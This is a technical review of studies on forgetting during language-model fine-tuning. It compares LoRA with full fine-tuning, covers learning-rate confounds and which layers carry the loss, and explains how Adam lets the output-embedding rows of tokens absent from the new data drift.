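*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) studied only LoRA, at six ranks from 8 to 256. It fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for 260 steps, either on instructions with model-written answers or on news articles newer than the model's original training data. It measured forgetting as the fine-tuned model's loss on Wikipedia text, treating the original model's predicted next token as the correct one.

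This measure detects changes that accuracy can miss. After 200 steps of fine-tuning on instructions, the model's accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but its answers differed from the original model's on 32.8% of the questions.

Forgetting rose as a power law in the number of trained parameters and the number of steps, plus a constant. The constant is needed because the original model's predictions are uncertain, which makes the measure of forgetting greater than zero before any training. Forgetting was also nearly linear in the loss on the new data (R² = 0.945 for instructions and 0.974 for news). Models with the same loss on the new data had forgotten about the same amount, whatever their rank.

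In these runs, a lower rank reduced forgetting mainly by reducing learning. Kalajdzievski concludes that stopping early or training fewer parameters can't prevent forgetting. That conclusion covers changes in rank and training length, but a different learning rate might have shifted the whole line relating forgetting to learning.

### Intruder dimensions

Learning less can't be the only reason that LoRA forgets less. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older transformer that fills in missing words, on six classification tasks. LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even though both reached about the same accuracy on the new tasks. The two methods also changed the weights in different ways.

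To see these marks, they used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern responds to one input direction v and produces one output direction u, with a strength σ called its singular value. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The strongest patterns after full fine-tuning closely matched the strongest ones before it, while LoRA added new ones.

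Shuttleworth and colleagues call a pattern in the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its direction is unlike every direction in the original matrix. Formally, a fine-tuned singular vector y is an intruder if

max cos(y, xᵢ) < ε,

where the xᵢ are all the singular vectors of the original matrix and ε is a chosen threshold. It may seem impossible for a vector to be unlike all of them, since together they span the whole space. But in n dimensions the largest of these cosines can be as low as 1/√n, which is 0.016 for n = 4,096.

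A small example shows how an intruder forms. Suppose a memory has four orthogonal inputs, which W multiplies by 4, 3, 2 and 1. These are the singular values of W. Adding the rank-one update 10vvᵀ, where v = (½, ½, ½, ½), increases each of W's sixteen entries by 2.5.

The strongest pattern in the new matrix has a singular value of 12.6, while the other three have values between 1 and 4. Its cosines with the four old directions are 0.58, 0.52, 0.47 and 0.43, so it counts as an intruder if the threshold is 0.6. Although the update has rank one, the lowest possible, it shifts the outputs for all four old inputs by 5 units. For example, the first input used to give (4, 0, 0, 0) and now gives (6.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5).

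Halving the intruder's singular value then shrinks the shifts in the old answers from 5 units to between 1.4 and 2.3. The update had raised the response to the new input v along v's direction from 2.5 to 12.5, and the halving lowers it to 6.3. If the new task only requires a response above 5, the memory still performs it and has recovered most of what it lost.

### Shrinking the intruders

Shuttleworth and colleagues did the same to real models. They found the strongest intruder in each weight matrix and multiplied its singular value by λ, where 1 leaves the model as it is and 0 removes the intruder. For Llama-2-7B they used the models that Biderman and colleagues had trained. With λ = 0.5, the results were:

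| Model | Change in new-task accuracy | Forgetting removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, rank 16 | −6.6% | 40% |
| Mathematics, rank 256 | +1.8% | 25% |
| Code, rank 16 | −0.6% | 24% |
| Code, rank 256 | −1.3% | 10% |

Shrinking an original pattern of similar strength instead made forgetting worse. The intruders therefore cause forgetting, and the model often doesn't need them at full strength for the new task. But most of the forgetting remained, and shrinking the intruders further could hurt performance on the new task. In the first model, shrinking them to 0.3 of their strength removed 46.5% of the forgetting but also 15% of the new accuracy.

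Counting intruders is less informative than shrinking them. Among RoBERTa models trained at different learning rates, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting, but a high learning rate increases both. In the Llama models, the correlation was 0.59. The count is also based only on output directions, although the damage depends on which inputs trigger the pattern. Suppose the old data in the small memory never use the fourth input, and the update adds 10v to the fourth column alone. The new pattern still counts as an intruder, with a largest cosine of 0.54, but the first three inputs give the same answers as before.

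The researchers suggest that intruders arise partly because LoRA multiplies two trained matrices, A and B, which exaggerates whatever is strongest in each. When they froze A, with all its singular values equal, and trained only B, far fewer strong intruders appeared. Intruders also became less common at high ranks, and a Llama model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048 had none among its strongest patterns.

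LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning in some settings. At high learning rates, RoBERTa reached about the same accuracy on the new task but acquired more intruder dimensions and forgot more of what it could do before. Fixing α at 8 instead of the usual 2r also produced intruder dimensions at every rank and caused much more forgetting. In another experiment, RoBERTa learned six tasks in a row, and the researchers merged each adapter into the weights before starting the next task. LoRA lost the earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, especially at low ranks, and each task added more intruder dimensions.

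### Learning rate as a confound

Liu and colleagues argue that the usual comparison favors LoRA because it uses only one learning rate per method. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the same mathematics questions as Biderman and colleagues, using four learning rates for each method, and saved each model at several points during training. For every saved LoRA model, there was a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. The same was true of a model the size of GPT-2 small, where higher LoRA ranks generally gave better trade-offs than lower ones.

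When they kept only the learning rate that gave each method its best mathematics score, they also reproduced the earlier result that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. However, the rate that is best for learning often causes a lot of forgetting. Full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less at a lower rate, and it ended up learning more and forgetting less than LoRA.

This is a strong objection to attributing LoRA's advantage to low rank, but it is less decisive against the original results on code. The 7-billion-parameter test used only mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found that full fine-tuning gave the better trade-off. A similar search over learning rates on code would be a harder test of the objection.

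Liu and colleagues found that forgetting depends on the choice of optimizer as well as on rank. They pretrained small models with either AdamW or Muon, then fine-tuned each model separately with both. The optimizer that matched pretraining gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting on mathematics, code and general instructions. They call this optimizer-model consistency.

Their explanation is that an optimizer shapes the activations as well as the weights. AdamW tends to move all weights by similar amounts, and models pretrained with it have activations with a few large entries and many small ones. Consider a row of four weights that all rise by 0.1. The output changes by 0.1 for the input (1, 0, 0, 0) but by 0.2 for (½, ½, ½, ½), which has the same length. Evenly spread changes therefore do less harm to the activations AdamW produces, but LoRA's update, a product of two thin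 matrices, generally can't be spread that evenly. The theory needs strong assumptions about the activations, so its account of LoRA's disadvantage is plausible but not established.

### Reaching the same loss by different routes

Rofin and colleagues used full fine-tuning to train four billion-parameter models on conversations at several constant learning rates, and compared them at equal training loss. The models trained at higher rates scored worse on tests of general ability. The main directions of their activations had also rotated further, on average, from those before fine-tuning.

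The difference arises because doubling the length of a step roughly doubles how far the activations turn but less than doubles the reduction in loss. For example, suppose a short step lowers the loss by 0.010 and turns the activations by 1 unit, while a step twice as long lowers the loss by 0.016 and turns them by 2. Reducing the loss by 0.16 then takes 16 short steps and 16 units of turning, or 10 long steps and 20 units. Most of the extra turning happened early in training.

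A schedule that takes short steps early should therefore help. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* sets the rate in inverse proportion to the square root of the current loss, up to a maximum. If the loss falls from 4 to 1, the rate doubles. This study compared the schedule with LoRA and ordinary full fine-tuning on questions about invented authors, and measured forgetting as the average change on four general benchmarks:

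| Method | Qwen3-4B: new task | Qwen3-4B: old tasks | Llama-3-8B: new task | Llama-3-8B: old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Full, lower learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| Full, loss-adaptive rate | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

The loss-adaptive runs could change every weight and still forgot less than LoRA, so a low rank isn't necessary for keeping old abilities. But LoRA might have done better with the same schedule. For the competing methods, the researchers also reported the model with the best score on the new task, the same criterion Biderman and colleagues used to choose their learning rates.

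Selecting models by their new-task score alone can lose general ability. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. Compared with the settings that gave the best new-task score, training with a lower learning rate and smaller batches gave a score 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on old tasks. The tool test has only 97 examples, so 1.03 points is a single example.

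Joshi and colleagues propose choosing the settings that maximize the sum of the gain on the new task and the change on old tasks. With settings chosen this way, ordinary fine-tuning was competitive with a method that trains a model on its own answers to limit forgetting. They did not study LoRA, but their criticism of how settings are chosen applies equally to it.

Lowering the learning rate alone worked much less well in the loss-adaptive study, perhaps because facts about invented authors are harder to learn than tool use, or because smaller batches gave the tool-use models more training steps.

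### Tasks in sequence

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) reports the most striking result in favour of LoRA. Pandey fine-tuned BERT, a model of the same kind as RoBERTa, on four language tasks in a row. On average, accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and by 0.6 points with LoRA at rank 8. However, final accuracy over all four tasks was higher with full fine-tuning (64.5%) than with LoRA (59.5%).

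From those figures, we can also calculate the models' average accuracy just after learning each task. It equals the final accuracy plus three quarters of the forgetting, because only three of the four tasks had time to be forgotten. That gives 79.4% for full fine-tuning and 60.0% for LoRA. Always giving the more common answer would score about 60% on these four tasks. The LoRA models therefore appear to have learned very little, which left them little to forget.

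The learning rate is the likely reason. Pandey used 0.00002 for both methods, whereas Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA learns best at about ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues, who got the opposite result when training on tasks in sequence, gave LoRA at rank 8 fifteen times the rate they used for full fine-tuning. Their LoRA models learned the first task as well as the fully fine-tuned ones. Neither Pandey's study nor Shuttleworth's shows how the methods would compare if each used the rate that best balances learning and forgetting.

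Pandey attributes LoRA's low forgetting to the frozen weights rather than to low rank itself. Forgetting dropped sharply once more than about 95% of the parameters were frozen, even without LoRA. This is consistent with later tasks reusing a stable set of features, but a model with so few trainable parameters may also forget less because it learns less. In translation, Liu and Niehues found no clear advantage for methods like LoRA over full fine-tuning.

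### Six adapters with similar budgets

If a low rank were what protects old knowledge, different adapters of similar size should cause similar amounts of forgetting. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) compared LoRA with five alternatives, choosing the learning rate separately for each method and training each model three times. They also reviewed 64 papers on adapter methods and could confirm in only seven that the researchers had used separate validation data to choose from at least three learning rates per method.

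These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on 20,000 programming examples. Before training, it solved 31.7% of the problems.

| Method | How it changes the weights | Problems solved | Rise in loss on Wikipedia text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Adds a low-rank update that starts at zero | 37.0% | 0.011 |
| DoRA | As LoRA, but sets the length of each row separately | 37.8% | 0.014 |
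| HRA | Multiplies by a series of reflections | 35.6% | 0.015 |
| MiLoRA | Trains the weakest original patterns | 37.8% | 0.023 |
| OFT | Rotates blocks of inputs | 39.0% | 0.025 |
| PiSSA | Trains the strongest original patterns | 40.5% | 0.043 |

LoRA forgot least in most of the language-model comparisons. PiSSA forgot four times as much as LoRA here, although its update has the same form and a similar size. PiSSA solved more of these problems but scored lowest of the six methods on a second programming test, so better learning doesn't fully account for its forgetting. It also forgot most whenever all the methods used the same learning rate and budget.

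MiLoRA, which starts from the weakest patterns in a weight matrix, forgot twice as much as LoRA. It should have forgotten least if the strongest patterns hold most of the old knowledge and training them therefore causes more forgetting. Weak patterns are evidently not the same as spare capacity, since they may still carry information that the model needs. Training can also turn an update away from the directions in which it started.

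Li and colleagues also restored parts of each trained model to their original directions. For all six methods, restoring the strongest patterns reduced forgetting more than restoring the middle or weakest ones. This agrees with the work on intruders. Intruders tend to rank among the strongest patterns, so restoring those patterns would remove them.

In some models, this repair also removed what the model had learned. After mathematics training at the largest budget, restoring LoRA's strongest patterns in Llama removed about half of the forgetting but cost 27 points of accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B it cost only one point. With PiSSA it removed nearly all the forgetting in Llama along with nearly all the mathematics. Whether new learning and damage to old knowledge use the same directions thus depends on the model and the method. (The study did not include full fine-tuning, so it can't settle the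 main comparison.)

### Why a low rank gives little protection

In the linear memory described earlier, the weight change for one new item, e bᵀ, has the lowest possible rank, but it does serious damage if the new input overlaps heavily with an old one. If old inputs are spread evenly over all directions, the average squared damage depends only on the total size of the weight change, not its rank. A low rank helps only when old inputs leave some directions unused and the update lies in those directions.

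LoRA could increase the overlap between unrelated inputs if A stays at its random starting values and only B is trained. At rank 16, A compresses inputs of 4,096 numbers to 16. Two unrelated inputs typically overlap by 0.016 before compression but by 0.25 afterwards, because random directions are much more alike in 16 dimensions. Learning the new item would then shift an unrelated old answer 16 times as far, making the squared error 256 times as large. Training A as well can avoid this, because A can turn toward the new input. At best, this reproduces the change e bᵀ that full fine-tuning would make.

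Keeping an update away from old knowledge takes information about where that knowledge is. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, point out that standard LoRA has no mechanism for this, and they add one. Before fine-tuning, they use a small sample of data resembling the old data to estimate how sharply the old loss curves as each number in A and B changes. They then train with the loss

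L_new + (λ/2) Δᵀ H Δ,

where Δ is the change in A and B, H is the estimated curvature and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Apart from λ, the second term is the local formula for forgetting, applied to the adapter alone. In a Llama model learning mathematics, the penalty improved the trade-off between learning and forgetting at the same rank. If a low rank had already kept the updates away from old knowledge, the penalty would have had little to add.

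LoRA also shows that a model can forget even when its original weights don't change. Removing the adapter restores the old model, but while the adapter is in place, each adapted layer adds the adapter's output to the original output, and the added part can outweigh the original. Freezing the original weights is therefore not enough to keep old and new learning separate. The adapter's update also has to avoid the directions that old inputs use, and limiting its rank doesn't ensure that.

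## Which layers carry the loss

Researchers have also looked for the part of the model where forgetting occurs. If forgetting happens because fine-tuning changes weights it doesn't need to change for the new task, freezing those weights should preserve old abilities without hurting performance on the new task.

Different studies have attributed the loss to the last layers, the early attention heads, the feed-forward blocks and the output embeddings. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing three questions: which layers change most, which layers' changes cause the loss, and where the model stored what it lost.

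### Change, cause and storage

Researchers identify which layers change most by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning, using either the distance the weights moved or the change in activations. A common measure for activations is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers calculate how similar a layer's activations are for every pair of inputs, then compare that pattern of similarities before and after training. A score of 1 means the pattern stayed the same. CKA compares two versions of a network on one set of inputs, while trace overlap compares two sets of inputs in one network.

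Neither measure shows what caused the forgetting. If fine-tuning rotates all of a layer's activations together, CKA stays at 1, but the next layer's weights are still fitted to the old directions, so its outputs are wrong. Large changes can also be harmless. When Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu rotated a second task's activations so that they were at right angles to the first task's, the final layer's weights changed a lot without any forgetting.

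Testing which layers cause forgetting requires an intervention, such as freezing part of a model during fine-tuning or resetting it to its pretrained weights afterwards. These methods can give opposite results. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and both are 1 after pretraining. Fine-tuning changes a to 2 and b to 0.6, so an input of 1 now gives 1.2 instead of 1, an error of 0.2. Resetting only b gives an output of 2, and resetting only a gives 0.6, so either reset increases the error. But if a had been frozen from the start, b might never have changed, and there might have been no error.

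Probes are relevant to the third question, but they can't show which weights put the information in a layer's activations, because every earlier layer contributes to those activations.

### Later layers in image networks

Early work on images suggested that forgetting occurs mainly in the later layers. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu trained three kinds of network on five categories of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five. They used CKA to compare each layer's representations before and after the second task, and found that similarity stayed high in the early layers and fell in the later ones. Resetting the highest layers to their weights from before the second task restored much more of the first task's accuracy than resetting the lowest.

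They also froze the lowest layers during the second task, and the networks learned it about as well as before. Those layers therefore don't need to change for the networks to learn the second task, but changing them may still harm performance on the first, which the test didn't measure.

The new linear classifiers that recovered most of the lost accuracy also suggest that the later layers carry the loss. They relied less on the last layers and more on earlier ones than classifiers trained before the forgetting did.

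This finding carries over only partly to language models. Each task had its own output layer, and the second task's started out random. Training that layer alone for a few passes through the data, before training the rest, reduced forgetting, so some of the damage to the later layers came from fitting them to an untrained output layer. Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model starts with the output embeddings from pretraining, so it avoids this source of damage.

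### BERT changes near the top

Studies of BERT found a similar pattern, though most measured change rather than forgetting. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) compared attention patterns before and after fine-tuning and found the largest changes in the last two layers for every task but one. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) found that the depth of the change varied with the task. The 12-layer model still behaved much like the original through layer 7 after fine-tuning on reading comprehension, but fine-tuning on parsing changed it from layer 4 or 5 upward.

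Merchant and colleagues also tested how many layers needed to change. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, performance dropped noticeably only when they froze the last two layers along with the rest. Fine-tuning lowered scores on their probes for grammar and meaning by less than 3 points, whereas a BERT with random weights scored 6 to 41 points below the pretrained model. The activations also changed much less on Wikipedia sentences than on text from the new task. Measuring change on the new task's data can therefore exaggerate how much the model has changed on text like its pretraining data.

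Two other studies suggest that the upper layers mostly rearrange information. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) found that fine-tuning moved groups of examples with different labels further apart in the upper layers but largely kept their relative positions. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) tested the fine-tuned model with probes trained before fine-tuning and with new ones. The old probes showed more damage in the upper layers than the new ones did. After fine-tuning on parts of speech, a new probe at layer 11 still scored 0.735, 0.100 lower than before.

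Pandey's freezing tests come closer to showing a cause. BERT still forgot a lot with ten or eleven of its twelve layers frozen, so changes near the output were enough to cause it. Pandey doesn't treat this as proof of a single mechanism.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that in the much larger OLMo2-32B, the large changes are also confined to the last few layers, with CKA above 0.98 up to layer 56. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) instead points to early attention heads and to feed-forward blocks in the middle and later layers. It relies on weight tracking and CKA, so it can't show which of these changes caused the forgetting.

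### Freezing parts of a translation model

In *Investigating Catastrophic Forgetting During Continual Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Gu and Feng (2020) took models that had learned to translate mostly news and trained them further on laws, medical text or speech. They froze one part of the model at a time during this further training, then did the reverse, training only that part.

Freezing any single part usually made little difference, probably because the others could change in its place. Freezing the output layer, however, reduced forgetting without making translations in the new domain worse. When each type of part was trained alone, the feed-forward blocks learned the new domain best and also forgot the most.

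Gu and Feng conclude that the output layer tends to preserve general knowledge, but their experiment shows only that changing that layer did harm. The old knowledge could be stored in earlier layers, and changing the output layer could still keep it from appearing in the translations.

Their second argument is only correlational. They estimated how much each weight mattered to the old task and found that the most important weights moved furthest, and they take this movement to be the cause of the forgetting. But a weight that strongly affects the output on news probably affects it on legal text too, so it gets strong gradients from both. It could move a long way without being the main cause of the forgetting.

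### Freezing can simply prevent learning

A frozen part can't forget, but it can't learn either. In the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, this accounts for most of the differences between parts of the model. Besides teaching Qwen 2.5 about invented places, they fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version on a mixture of real facts it already knew and real facts it didn't. They let only some of the weights change, then tested it on other facts it had known:

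| Weights that could change | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention blocks | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward blocks, shrinking matrices | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Feed-forward blocks, expanding matrices | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| Feed-forward blocks, all | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |

Forgetting rises with learning down the table, and the attention blocks learned almost none of the new facts, so the first and fourth rows don't establish that forgetting happens in the feed-forward blocks. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that forgetting here depends on how much new knowledge the model learns, not on where it is learned. In models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, and they had to train only a single attention matrix per block to prevent it.

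Selective freezing can still be useful when the aim is to teach a format or a style, because blocking new facts is then an advantage. After training on general instructions, the attention-only model had lost 0.9 points of factual accuracy from its peak, compared with 7.4 for full fine-tuning, and it followed instructions only slightly less well. But to show that a part of the model causes unnecessary forgetting, researchers have to freeze that part and find that the model still learns just as much.

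### Output embeddings of rare tokens

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found such a part. They fine-tuned six models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on 40 million tokens of Korean, without replay, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English text and computer code.

They divided each model into input embeddings, output embeddings and the body, which is all the layers in between. They then sorted the weights into bands by typical gradient size, measured as the square root of v, the Adam optimizer's running average of each weight's squared gradient. The lowest band contained weights with typical gradients below 0.000001, and the two bands above it each covered a tenfold range. In each run they froze one band in one part of the model.

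Freezing the lowest band of the output embeddings removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of the six models, and none of the five learned less Korean. Freezing the same band of the input embeddings or the body changed forgetting by less than 3%.

That comparison is lopsided, because the lowest band holds about three quarters or more of the output embeddings but only about 1% of the body. So Han and colleagues also froze an equal number of body weights, starting with those that had the smallest gradients. The table gives the share of forgetting removed, with the change in learning in parentheses:

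| Model | Output embeddings, lowest band | Body, same number of weights | Body, highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 31.4% (+5.2%) | 11.2% (+7.5%) | 56.3% (−40.7%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.7% (+2.0%) | 0.4% (+0.2%) | 43.8% (−23.8%) |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37.0% (+0.1%) | 2.9% (−0.4%) | 57.0% (−13.5%) |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31.3% (+1.6%) | 4.4% (−0.4%) | 25.5% (−1.0%) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51.0% (+4.4%) | 12.3% (−9.4%) | 26.8% (−36.3%) |

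Han and colleagues say that forgetting and learning occupy separate parts of the model. The last column doesn't support that. In three of the five models, freezing the highest band of the body removed more forgetting than freezing the output embeddings did. What sets the output embeddings apart is that freezing them costs nothing. (Some of the reduction in the last column may come simply from learning less Korean, as in the experiments on facts.)

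The weights with the smallest gradients belong mostly to tokens that rarely or never appear in the Korean text. Freezing the rows of all tokens that occurred fewer than 1,000 times removed 38% to 71% of the forgetting in the same five models. Freezing randomly chosen rows worked much worse. In Qwen, it removed 12% of the forgetting and 4.5% of the learning, although it also froze about 30% fewer weights than the lowest band contains.

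The sixth model, Pythia-160M, collapsed at the learning rate where it learned the most Korean. Its loss on the old text rose by about 3.1 nats, which cuts the average probability of the correct token by 95%, and freezing the output band made forgetting slightly worse. At a learning rate 30 times lower, forgetting fell to about 0.5 nats, and freezing the same band removed 69% of it. So the exception seems to come from the learning rate rather than the model's small size, probably because the higher rate damaged too much of the model for freezing one band to help.

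### Why the row of an absent token moves

Training on Korean changes the output row even for an English word that never appears in the training text, because of how the model calculates probabilities.

Let h be the final activation vector and wₜ the output row of token t. The token's score is h·wₜ, and the softmax function turns the scores of all the tokens into probabilities that add up to 1. If y is the correct next token, the loss is −ln p(y). Its gradient with respect to each row is

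(pₜ − 1) h if t is the correct token, and pₜ h if it is not.

Training moves weights against the gradient, so it pulls the correct token's output row toward h and pushes every other token's row away, in proportion to the probability the model gave that other token. The English word "because" is never the correct token in Korean text, so training on Korean only pushes its row away. An input embedding row, however, changes only when its token appears in the text. In the five models with separate input and output tables, every output weight received a gradient, but 35% to 51% of the input embedding weights never did.

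The push on an absent token is tiny. If the model gives "because" a probability of one in a million, the gradient is h divided by a million. Under plain gradient descent the row would hardly move. Adam changes each weight by

−η m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate, m is the average of recent gradients and ε is a small constant, usually 0.00000001, that prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects m and v early in training, which makes no difference here.) Suppose a weight's gradient is always 0.000001. Then m and √v are both 0.000001, and the weight moves by 99% of the learning rate at every step. A weight whose gradient is always 0.1 moves hardly any further. As in the artificial grammar experiment, what counts is a steady push, and the row of an absent token gets one.

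Over 120 steps, the net movement of the weights with the smallest gradients was 67% to 90% of the total distance they travelled. For a random walk, the figure would be about 9%.

The movement harms English because Korean and English context vectors are not orthogonal. If a row moves by −c·h during training on a Korean context h, its score in an English context h′ changes by −c(h·h′). The same interference occurs in the linear memory, but here Adam enlarges a correction that should have been negligible. A language model's activations tend to share a common direction, so nearly all English contexts are affected. In three models trained on Korean, 66% to 81% of the squared length of the drift in absent tokens' rows lay along a single direction, compared with 3% to 13% for frequent tokens.

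This account suggests a simple remedy, raising ε for the output embeddings alone. With ε at 0.0001, the weight with a steady gradient of 0.000001 moves by only 1% of the learning rate, while the one with a gradient of 0.1 moves almost as far as before. Han and colleagues tested this on eight models of up to 12 billion parameters. In the seven that didn't collapse, it cut forgetting by 39% to 68%, generally without reducing what the models learned. For Pythia-410M, the reduction ranged from about 5% to 47% over six runs, and the runs with the least benefit also learned less Korean.

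A lower loss could mean only that the probabilities were better calibrated, so benchmark scores were also measured, using a milder setting of ε and mathematical text with 1% replay. Pythia-6.9B's average score fell by 3.2 points with ordinary training and by 0.5 points with the higher ε.

### LoRA's frozen output layer

LoRA normally leaves the output embeddings frozen, and training them can greatly increase forgetting. With a rank-16 adapter, Qwen's loss on the old text rose by 0.121 nats after training on Korean. When Han and colleagues also trained the output embeddings, it rose by 2.820 nats, 23 times as much, and the model learned less Korean. Raising ε for the output embeddings reduced the increase to 0.252 nats.

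Qwen uses a single table for its input and output embeddings, so unfreezing the output also split the table in two. But TinyLlama has separate tables, and forgetting still rose 16-fold when its output was unfrozen.

The low rank may still help reduce forgetting. The adapters used a learning rate ten times the one for full fine-tuning. At that higher rate, TinyLlama with frozen output embeddings forgot 5.129 nats without the adapter and 0.062 with it. At the normal rate for full fine-tuning, freezing the output embeddings alone cut forgetting from 0.355 to 0.188 nats. A comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning therefore tests both a low-rank update and a frozen output layer. The frozen layer could account for part of LoRA's advantage whenever the new data leave out much of the old vocabulary.

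### Repairing the rows afterwards

Putting the drifted rows back recovers little or none of the forgetting, though it should recover a third or more if their drift causes that much. Han and colleagues removed various fractions of the shared drift from three trained models, and the best result recovered 4.6% of the forgetting. Removing all of the shared drift left forgetting about the same or slightly worse. It also reduced what the models had learned of Korean, and OLMo lost more than it had gained. In a separate run with 1% replay, returning the rows of absent tokens fully to their old values made forgetting worse, and the harm grew from 12% early in training to 69% at the end.

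Their explanation is the one in the example with a and b. While the rows drift, other changes partly compensate for the damage, and a later edit removes the drift but leaves those compensating changes in place. They found some of these changes in the same rows. When they kept the shared drift but removed the rest of each row's change, forgetting was 1.6 to 2.4 times as bad. They could not establish whether the body had also compensated.

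Moving every weight partway back toward its original value worked much better. In Qwen, moving the weights back by 5% to 50% reversed 11% to 81% of the forgetting and lost 1% to 30% of the learning. This reduces the drift and the adjustments together, much as blending did in Abro and Tahir's experiments. Resetting the later layers of the image networks also worked, perhaps because the earlier layers had hardly changed and still produced the activations that the original later layers had been trained on.

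### How the location depends on the data

Korean is close to a worst case for this mechanism because it leaves so many English tokens unused. Han and colleagues define vocabulary deficiency as the share of positions in the old text whose correct token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For the Pythia models, this share was 34% when the new data was mathematical text, 56% when it was code and 63% when it was Korean. Forgetting rose in the same order, from 0.043 to 0.080 to 0.657 nats in Pythia-410M, and two other models showed the same order.

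The comparison covers only three datasets, and the Korean runs used higher learning rates, which exaggerates the last jump. Across models, the correlation between deficiency and forgetting was 0.60, below the passing threshold of 0.7 that the researchers had set in advance. A token count may help someone choose between datasets for one model, but it can't predict how much that model will forget.

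To separate the language from the type of training, they fine-tuned three models on instructions in English (Alpaca) and in Korean (KoAlpaca). These are the shares of forgetting removed by holding each part still, or by slowing the output embeddings with a higher ε:

| Part | Pythia-410M, English | Pythia-410M, Korean | Pythia-1.4B, English | Pythia-1.4B, Korean | Qwen, English | Qwen, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
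| Attention blocks | 16% | 43% | 7% | 30% | 17% | 16% |
| Feed-forward blocks | 28% | 8% | 40% | 48% | 45% | 26% |
| All output embeddings | 3% | −4% | 0% | −2% | 12% | 47% |
| Output embeddings, higher ε | 15% | 30% | 6% | 33% | 6% | 43% |

With English instructions, the feed-forward blocks mattered most in all three models, and freezing them cost 4% to 15% of the learning. With Korean instructions, the higher ε removed two to seven times as large a share of the forgetting as it had with English. Freezing the feed-forward blocks now cost 16% to 26% of the learning, so it had become a poor bargain even where it reduced forgetting. (Only Pythia-410M used the same learning rate for both languages.)

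The two bottom rows are hard to reconcile. In the Pythia models, freezing all the output embeddings did not reduce forgetting in the Korean runs, yet slowing the updates to some of them removed about 30% of it. Han and colleagues suggest that the embeddings of frequent tokens were compensating for the drift, so freezing all the embeddings stopped both the drift and the compensation. That may be right, but when TinyLlama trained on ordinary Korean text, freezing all the embeddings worked as well as raising ε.

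Attention's role in forgetting is also unsettled. Freezing attention removed 43% and 30% of the forgetting in the two Pythia models on Korean instructions while barely reducing learning, which is about as good as the higher ε. But the attention blocks contain many weights, and freezing them also alters the activations that change the output rows. The same forgetting can therefore count toward both attention and the output rows, and their shares can add up to more than 100%. Han and colleagues leave open whether attention causes any forgetting of its own.

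A remedy that targets one part of the model can therefore fail on other data. Zheng and colleagues recommended freezing the lowest layers, but when Qwen trained on Korean text, freezing its six lowest layers made forgetting slightly worse and reduced learning by 11%. Raising ε in the body, where most of the forgetting from English instructions seems to arise, removed about a third of that forgetting in both Qwen and Pythia-1.4B. It did not reduce learning in Qwen, but it reduced Pythia's by 6.7%.

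### Damage in one place, knowledge in another

A model uses its output embeddings to score every possible next token. If they give English tokens too low a score, the loss on English text rises even if every earlier layer processes English as well as before. These results therefore don't show that the model stores its knowledge of English in the output embeddings.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* describes a case where this may have happened. Its small bilingual transformer stopped writing French well before its internal representations of French broke down. Many French tokens would be rare or absent in the English data, so their output rows would have drifted steadily under Adam, and the paper attributes fast suppression to this kind of push. However, the study didn't test the output rows separately. Drifting rows are also a less natural explanation for the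 results on its artificial grammar, where fine-tuning removed certain combinations of symbols but not the symbols themselves.

Because the repairs failed, parts of the model upstream of the table may also be damaged. By the end of training, the old rows no longer fit the rest of the model, so restoring them is not enough to undo the damage.

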